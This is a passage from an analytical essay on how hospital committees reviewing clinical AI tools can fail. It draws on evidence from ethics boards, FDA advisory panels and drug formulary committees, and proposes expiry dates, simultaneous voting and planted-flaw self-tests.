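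Expiry dates create a lot of work. In the Ontario survey, members of the ten committees spent about 1,644 hours a year on roughly 58 reviews of new drugs, or 28 hours per review. At that rate, as a rough estimate, Duke would need 1,470 hours a year, or three quarters of a full-time job, to renew all 52 of the models it was managing in 2022 every year. If it renewed only 12 high-risk tools every year and gave each of the other 40 a four-hour check every three years, it would need about 390 hours a year. A renewal may take less time than a first review if the monitoring data are ready, and much more if nobody has collected them.

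A good tool could also lapse because someone forgot a form. Patients would lose an alert that worked, and the nurses who relied on it would have no warning. The hospital can reduce this risk by reminding the owners 90 days before the expiry date and allowing one 60-day extension. A second extension should require a committee vote, since granting extensions to anyone who asks would make the date meaningless, much as the exceptional purchases in Chile undermined the formulary.

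Automatic expiry is probably worth the work for pilots and for tools that could seriously hurt someone. The hospital could let a low-risk tool, such as a scheduling assistant, run past its expiry date and ask its owner to confirm that people still use it. If the tool no longer has an owner, the hospital should find one or switch the tool off.

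## How review committees fail, and whether they protect patients

An expiry date ensures that a committee will vote on a tool again, but the second vote can be as careless as the first. Committees that review drugs and research have approved proposals without examining them, corrected documents but missed a danger, and deferred to whoever seemed most expert. They have also taken on more work than they could do, lost track of what staff were using, and assumed someone else was checking. Most of the evidence comes from ethics boards and the FDA's advisory panels, because AI committees are too new to have much of a record.

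### Approval without scrutiny

A committee approves without scrutiny when it votes yes without checking the claims its decision depends on. GAO tested ethics boards for this in an undercover investigation that ended in March 2009. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how investigators invented a device to help women heal after surgery, which FDA guidance would treat as a significant risk. They wrote a vague protocol from material they found online, forged a medical licence for the lead researcher, and sent everything to three independent ethics boards (IRBs).

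Two of the boards asked questions the investigators couldn't answer. One wanted the results of animal tests that the protocol mentioned, and the other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. The third board asked for minor edits, judged the device "probably very safe" and approved it unanimously. The investigators had told this board that the FDA had cleared the device, and nobody there checked the FDA's online database, which had no record of it.

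ProPublica identified the third board as Coast IRB, a Colorado company. Coast said it had thought its members' professional credentials protected the system. It agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and later closed, according to GAO.

One approval in three can't show how often IRBs fail, because the investigators picked boards with light initial paperwork, and even in a random sample, one out of three would be compatible with a true rate from 1% to 91%. But a dishonest company would also look for an easy board, so the test was realistic in that respect.

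Nobody appears to have tried this on an AI committee. A committee that accepts a vendor's word that the FDA has cleared a sepsis alert would repeat Coast's mistake, when it could search the FDA's records in a few minutes. Phoning the people who built the tool would take only a little longer. The GAO investigators did everything by internet or fax, and Kutz acknowledges that a conversation would have revealed their lack of expertise.

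### Paperwork in place of risk

Committees can also work hard on the wrong thing. *Consent form heterogeneity in cancer trials* (Koyfman, Agre and colleagues, 2013) compared the consent forms that national research groups supplied for 56 cancer trials with the versions that IRBs at seven academic institutions approved. The approved forms averaged 17 pages, up from 13, and required about one more year of schooling to read.

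*Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* describes two studies submitted to a total of 35 IRBs. Fifteen boards asked for changes to the consent documents, but only four asked for changes to the protocol. About a third of the consent changes concerned readability, wording or grammar, which suggests that many boards were at least trying to make the forms clearer.

A longer form is no worse if the extra pages describe a real danger, but length can make the danger harder to find. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) asked 334 healthy volunteers to imagine joining a stroke trial. Each read one of three forms and then answered 14 questions about the trial:

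| Form | Pages | Reading level (US school grade) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, from a real drug trial | 21 | Just below 11th | 65.7% |
| Shorter and plainer | 14 | Just below 6th | 79.3% |
| Brief summary | 3 | Below 6th | 69.3% |

The summary was as easy to read as the 14-page form but did no better than the original, so a form can also leave out too much. Unlike real patients, the volunteers couldn't question the research staff. A drug company wrote the original form, so the trial doesn't show how much of the problem comes from IRBs. But Emanuel and colleagues cite earlier research in which boards commonly insisted on standard passages averaging 463 words, written at an 11th-grade level.

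They also point out that the consent form is the only part of the process a board can review in advance. The board never hears the researcher's conversation with the patient, which may matter more.

A consent form can go through all this editing and still omit the main risk. Between 2004 and 2009, researchers at 22 American sites gave premature babies either a lower or a higher level of oxygen, both within professional guidelines. Fewer babies in the lower group developed an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more of them died. In 2013 the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) found that the IRB at the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, had approved consent forms that left out the possible extra risk of eye disease in one group and of death in the other. OHRP then suspended its enforcement while it wrote guidance on which risks a form must mention. GAO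 reported that the guidance was still unfinished in January 2023.

AI review shows signs of the same problem. In the Duke working group's interviews, some small review teams concentrated on the developer's own performance figures, privacy and legal compliance. These matter, but even a perfect privacy questionnaire doesn't show who will answer a sepsis alert at 3 a.m. A committee could use its last year of minutes to count how many of its requests changed a tool, its threshold or its workflow, and how many changed only a document.

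### Deference and herding

Committee members can defer, keeping quiet because someone else in the room seems to know more, or herd, voting with earlier voters against their own judgment. Herding can be sensible for each member and still mislead anyone who relies on the vote.

Suppose five members vote on an AI tool, and each independently has a 70% chance of judging it correctly. If they vote secretly, all five agree 17% of the time, and only about one in 70 of those unanimous votes is wrong.

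Now suppose they vote aloud in turn. If the first two agree, the third has a good reason to follow them despite private doubts, because two opinions outweigh one, and the fourth and fifth follow too. If the first two disagree, the rest vote as if no one had voted yet. The committee is unanimous 58% of the time, and about one unanimous vote in six is wrong. The majority is right almost as often as before (82% of the time instead of 84%), but unanimity is much weaker evidence that the committee is right.

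The FDA's advisory panels offer a way to test whether real experts behave like this. Their members are outside specialists who advise on difficult drug and device applications. They used to vote aloud in sequence, but from 2007 they voted simultaneously. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used this change to estimate that about half of panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Because earlier votes often agreed with their assessment, panelists went against it to follow others in only 9% of sequential votes. Temporary members were more prone to herding than regular ones. These estimates depend on a model of how panelists think, since nobody can observe their private assessments.

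*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 563 panel meetings from 1999 to 2016. About 45% of votes were unanimous before the change and 26% afterwards, or 32% after adjustment for differences between the meetings. Slightly more than half of the adjusted fall was linked to broader discussion, in which members covered more varied topics, put more of their questions to one another and shared the speaking time more equally. The paper's explanation is that members who can't see how others vote before casting their own votes have more reason to find out beforehand what the others know.

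The drugs that panels recommended also seem to have caused fewer unexpected safety problems after panels stopped voting in sequence. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, 14 of 43 (33%) later received one when the panel had voted in sequence, compared with 6 of 68 (9%) after the change. The difference remained after adjusting for newer drugs' shorter time on the market. Withdrawals also fell, from 6 of 70 drugs to 5 of 145, but these numbers are too small to be conclusive.

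Every panel changed its voting method at about the same time, so the study has no comparison group. The paper adjusts for the FDA's tightening of its conflict-of-interest rules in those years, but something else may also have changed. I still find this evidence unusually useful because it links how a committee works to what later happened with the products it reviewed.

*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* reports that later speakers on the panel for heart and circulation devices often ended up in the minority, under both voting methods. This should rarely happen if later speakers simply follow earlier ones. But the study included only meetings with a split vote, so it left out any in which everyone had followed the first speakers.

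*Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* counted the words that members spoke at 49 meetings between 2011 and 2016, after the voting change. Members spoke about 1,230 words each on average. Women spoke 187 fewer words than men after adjustment for other differences, and members who were neither physicians nor biostatisticians spoke 213 fewer than physicians. Members who spoke more were more likely to vote against the majority. Speaking up may make dissent easier, or people who disagree may have more to say.

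Members of the Chilean drug committees also felt unable to challenge specialists. On an AI committee, members could defer to one another. The nurses may leave the model to the data scientist, while the data scientist may assume that the intensive care doctor has checked whether the ward can respond to the alerts. Michigan's rule that endorsement must be unanimous offers less protection than it seems to if members vote aloud, because the last to vote would have to block the tool in front of colleagues who have all just supported it.

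Members can remedy this with little effort by writing down their main concern before the discussion, discussing all the concerns, and then voting at the same time. UCSF's drug committee already votes electronically, which would serve the same purpose as a simultaneous vote as long as members can't see the running total.

### More work than a committee can do

Overload makes the other failures more likely. When Johns Hopkins had about 2,400 studies, its review board did not individually discuss most new ones. If a committee had twelve items to cover in 85 minutes, the length of UCSF's drug committee meetings, each would get about seven minutes.

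AI committees also tend to take on more to review. Duke's programme covers simple formulas as well as machine learning, and the Tampa committee has a subcommittee for 3D printing. A broad remit makes sense because a bad formula can hurt a patient too, but each addition leaves less time for the committee's other work.

Suppose a committee can do 20 full reviews a year and receives 30 requests. After three years, 30 tools are waiting, and a new request has to wait a year and a half. If each approved tool also needs a yearly check that takes a quarter as long as a full review, checking 40 approved tools takes up half the committee's capacity, and the backlog grows by 20 tools a year instead of 10. Advocate's quick screen for low-risk tools matters because, without something like it, the committee has to choose between a growing queue and hurried reviews.

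Committees under pressure often measure their speed. Nine of the 11 IRBs in GAO's sample collected performance data, mostly on measures such as turnaround time, number of reviews, customer satisfaction and compliance with rules. A Penn State official told a federal webinar that the IRB's staff had shortened their own turnaround time but then found that researchers were taking longer. Speed is useful to know, but a committee that reports only speed will look better if it reviews less carefully.

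### When staff go around the committee

A committee's decisions have little effect if staff can easily bypass it. The clearest example for drugs is the Chilean hospital where exceptional purchases far outnumbered formulary applications. Its committee could have reviewed every application perfectly and still had almost no influence on what doctors prescribed.

Doctors can go around the committee even more easily with AI, because they can use a public chatbot on a phone, whereas someone has to buy an unlisted drug for them. The harm is also harder to trace, since the record may contain an unlabeled summary written by a chatbot. Staff who expect punishment have a reason to hide this use, so a survey that asks for names will undercount it.

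A hospital can estimate how many unapproved AI tools it has missed by comparing two separate searches. Suppose 30 such tools appear in its network logs and 20 in an anonymous staff survey, with 12 on both lists. The logs include 12 of the survey's 20 tools, or 60%. If they include the same share of all the unapproved tools, the total is about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. The two searches together found 38, so about 12 remain unknown.

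Ecologists use this method to count animals. It assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a tool more likely to appear on the other. In a hospital, popular tools will probably appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. Tools that staff use only on their own phones, away from the hospital's network, will never appear in the logs.

The list also helps the committee decide what to approve. If 40 nurses are using the same chatbot to translate discharge instructions, the hospital has an unmet need as well as a breach of policy. Banning the chatbot without offering an alternative would probably leave the need in place and make its use harder to detect.

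### When everyone relies on someone else

Responsibility can be spread over so many bodies that each assumes another has done the work. GAO's undercover investigators showed this with a second trick. They invented an IRB with made-up officials and a mailbox for an office, and the federal health department registered it online without any human contact. The department then approved the fake device company's formal promise to follow the research rules, which named the fake IRB as the reviewer. This approval was a step towards applying for federal money.

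The fake IRB advertised "Fast Approval!", and a real company sent it materials for a trial involving invasive surgery. According to Kutz, the law required the department to consider whether the boards named in such applications were adequate, but OHRP's director said he would need more staff to do that.

OHRP and the FDA share the job of inspecting many IRBs. OHRP's officials told GAO that they had not reassigned staff to do more inspections partly because they saw the two agencies' inspections as complementary. Until 2018, OHRP was unsure whether it had authority over independent boards, so it made no routine inspections of them. It completed its first such inspection in 2022.

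Several reviewers are better than one, but only if each does a full review. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 80% of serious flaws. Three such reviewers working independently would miss fewer than one flaw in 100. If each relied on the other two and caught only 40%, the three would miss about 22%, slightly more than the 20% one careful reviewer would miss alone.

Hospital AI is vulnerable to this failure. Most hospitals that use predictive models hold more than one body accountable for evaluating them, and some said in the national survey that they didn't know how many of their models anyone had checked. The committee may rely on the vendor, the vendor on the hospital's local testing, and the hospital on the FDA, which may never have reviewed the tool. The committee's record should name who checked each important claim and explain how, rather than just say "Reviewed by IT."

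### Whether ethics boards protect participants

A system with all these failures could still protect people well on the whole, but nobody knows whether IRBs do. GAO reported in 2023 that neither OHRP nor the FDA had assessed how effectively IRBs protect research participants, although federal bodies had been recommending since the late 1990s that someone find a way to measure this.

What the agencies do measure is whether boards follow the rules, and they measure it unevenly:

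| Fiscal years 2010 to 2021 | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections completed | 1,599 | 88 |
| Average per year | 133 | 7 |
| Share of organisations with IRBs inspected per year | About 13% | Less than 1% |
| What an inspection covers | Up to 3 studies, minutes and interviews | 30 to 50 studies, minutes, interviews, and 1 or 2 live meetings |
| Result | 4% led to official action | 42% found that the IRB had broken rules |

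OHRP completed only one routine inspection in each of the two years before the pandemic. The large gap in the last row of the table partly reflects differences in what the agencies count. The FDA's 4% leaves out problems it considered too minor for official action, and two thirds of OHRP's inspections followed a complaint or other specific concern. Even so, OHRP found violations by IRBs in 52% of its routine inspections. An inspector who reads 30 studies also probably finds more problems than one who reads three.

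The most common problems in the FDA's warning letters were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. These are real violations, but a board with perfect minutes can still approve a dangerous study. The data behind the inspections were also unreliable. One organisation reported the combined number of studies reviewed by its eight boards as the figure for each board, so it appeared to review eight times as much research as it did.

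#### What has happened since

GAO's website still lists all four of its recommendations as open, two of them partly addressed, with the latest updates from mid-2024. The FDA calculated that inspecting every IRB once every five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times as many as it was doing, so its five-year schedule covers only independent boards. The agency also began testing remote inspections.

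The agencies have mostly held discussions about boards' effectiveness. SACHRP (2023), the health secretary's advisory committee on research protections, recommended more money for inspections and training, but acknowledged that these are only proxies for protecting people. It also asked for research grants to find better measures. At the agencies' October 2024 webinar, summarised in OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024), experts discussed four approaches: checking studies after approval, accreditation and peer review, participants' experiences, and the quality of a board's deliberations. The moderator, Holly Taylor, concluded that the field does not yet know how to measure any of the components well. *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, a policy paper from the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures, urges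 Congress to require the health department to develop specific measures.

In a 2021 survey of administrators at accredited research institutions, 73% of respondents thought accreditation strengthened the protection of participants. But only 41% of those invited responded, and their institutions had already paid for accreditation. FDA and OHRP officials told GAO that there was no evidence that accreditation improves the quality of IRBs. Hospitals considering the Joint Commission's AI certificate should likewise expect participating hospitals to have more confidence in it than the evidence supports.

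#### Why prevented harm is hard to count

*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 198 studies of ethics review. Three quarters of them examined administrative processes, only seven studied research participants, and none was a controlled trial. The University of Pennsylvania consortium on research oversight points out that the burdens of IRB review are well studied but its benefits are not. Injuries that review prevents are harder to count than delays because they leave no record.

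Actual injuries are also a poor measure of how well a board does its work. At the webinar, Luke Gelinas, who chairs IRBs at Advarra, argued that counting them would mislead because a participant may suffer harm that no board could have foreseen, and a careless board may approve a dangerous study in which no one happens to be hurt.

Suppose a trial has 500 participants, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of serious injury. The IRB requires an extra blood test that halves the risk. The chance that nobody is injured is 61% without the test and 78% with it, so most such trials would have no injuries whether or not the board required the test. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 47,000 participants in each group, or 94 trials of this size with the extra test and 94 without.

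Later research sometimes shows what harm a committee prevented. Hospitals restricted the use of the sepsis drug Xigris. Based on the bleeding rates in the drug's main trial, about 15 of every 1,000 patients who did not receive it because of these restrictions may have avoided a serious bleed. Hospitals could not have known when they wrote the restrictions that these patients were missing no benefit, because the trials that found no benefit came later.

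The studies that could have detected whether IRBs prevent harm have not been done, so the lack of evidence that they do is only weak evidence that they don't. It also doesn't justify assuming that they work. IRBs certainly take time and money, and a requirement that delays useful research can hurt patients too.

### What formulary restrictions do to cost and care

Formulary committees should be easier to evaluate, since hospitals record what they charge for drugs and how long patients stay. *Hospital drug formularies and use of hospital services* combined a survey of hospitals' drug policies in Washington State with data on patients discharged in 1989. Limiting the number of drugs in a category had different effects for different diseases:

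| Patients' condition | Change in total hospital charges |
|---|---|
| Gastrointestinal disease | Lower |
| Asthma | Lower |
| Cardiovascular disease | Higher |
| Infectious disease | No effect |

Restricting the availability of drugs reduced pharmacy charges but made no difference to total charges, because increases in other charges tended to cancel out the savings.

A cheaper drug could raise a hospital's total costs while a pharmacy that looks only at its own budget reports a success. If a cheaper heart drug saves $40 per patient but one patient in 20 stays an extra day at $1,500, the extra days cost an average of $75 per patient, and the hospital loses $35 per patient overall.

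The study is old, and the hospitals chose their own restrictions, so hospitals with tight formularies may have differed in other ways. It also measured charges and length of stay, not whether patients recovered. The result is a good argument against restricting every category in the same way, but it can't show whether formularies make patients healthier or sicker.

AI committees could repeat the pharmacy's mistake of saving money in one budget while adding costs elsewhere. A committee that refuses a note-writing tool saves the licence fee, but doctors may spend longer on their notes. One that approves a cheap sepsis alert may save money in the IT budget while nurses spend hours on false alarms. The committee should compare spending and staff time across the whole hospital, and look at patients' results separately.

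### How an AI committee could test itself

There is even less evidence on whether AI committees help patients. The Duke interviews describe how health systems organise their reviews and who has the power to refuse a tool, but they don't compare patients' outcomes under strong and weak committees. The national survey counts evaluations but doesn't show whether any of them changed a hospital's decision.

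A committee can't wait for a study of deaths, but it can find out whether it notices serious flaws. Mock protocols are among the methods experts have suggested for IRBs, according to GAO, though few boards have adopted them. An AI committee could do the same by having someone plant a flaw in a made-up proposal and submit it through the normal process:

| Planted flaw | How a careful reviewer would find it |
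|---|---|
| The vendor claims FDA clearance that it doesn't have | Search the FDA's records |
| A sepsis model uses antibiotic orders as a predictor | Read the list of predictors |
| The reported AUROC includes scores from after sepsis began | Ask which scores the vendor counted |
| The alert needs a nurse at night, but the ward has none free | Ask the head nurse |

The hospital should tell members that it will run such tests, but not when. Someone outside the committee, such as the head of quality, should know which proposals are fake and stop them before anyone signs a contract. Some of the fake proposals should be sound, because otherwise a committee that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

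Small numbers limit what the tests can show. A committee that catches all of ten planted flaws could still be missing up to 26% of similar flaws, at 95% confidence. At two tests a year, it would take five years to establish that. If ten hospitals each ran two tests a year and caught every flaw, the upper limit on the group's overall miss rate would be 14% after one year, but the combined result could fail to reveal one weak committee.

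Two tests a year would also take 56 hours if each review took 28 hours, the average for new drugs in the Ontario survey. That is a lot for a committee with a backlog, but the committee can learn more from missing a single flaw than from another year of turnaround figures.

A large health system could run the kind of controlled trial that Nicholls and colleagues couldn't find for ethics boards. It could randomly assign low-risk tools to a full or short review, then compare the problems that staff report over the next year. If the full reviews didn't prevent more problems than the short ones, the committee could switch to short reviews for low-risk tools and use the time saved to review riskier ones.

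A committee should also track how the tools it refuses perform elsewhere. The researchers who studied the FDA's panels couldn't tell whether a rejected drug would have done well, because such drugs rarely reach the market. But an AI tool that one hospital refuses may already be in use at another. Once a year, the committee could ask a few similar hospitals how the tools it refused have performed there. Several successes would suggest that it is asking for too much evidence, or that its wards are less unusual than it thought.
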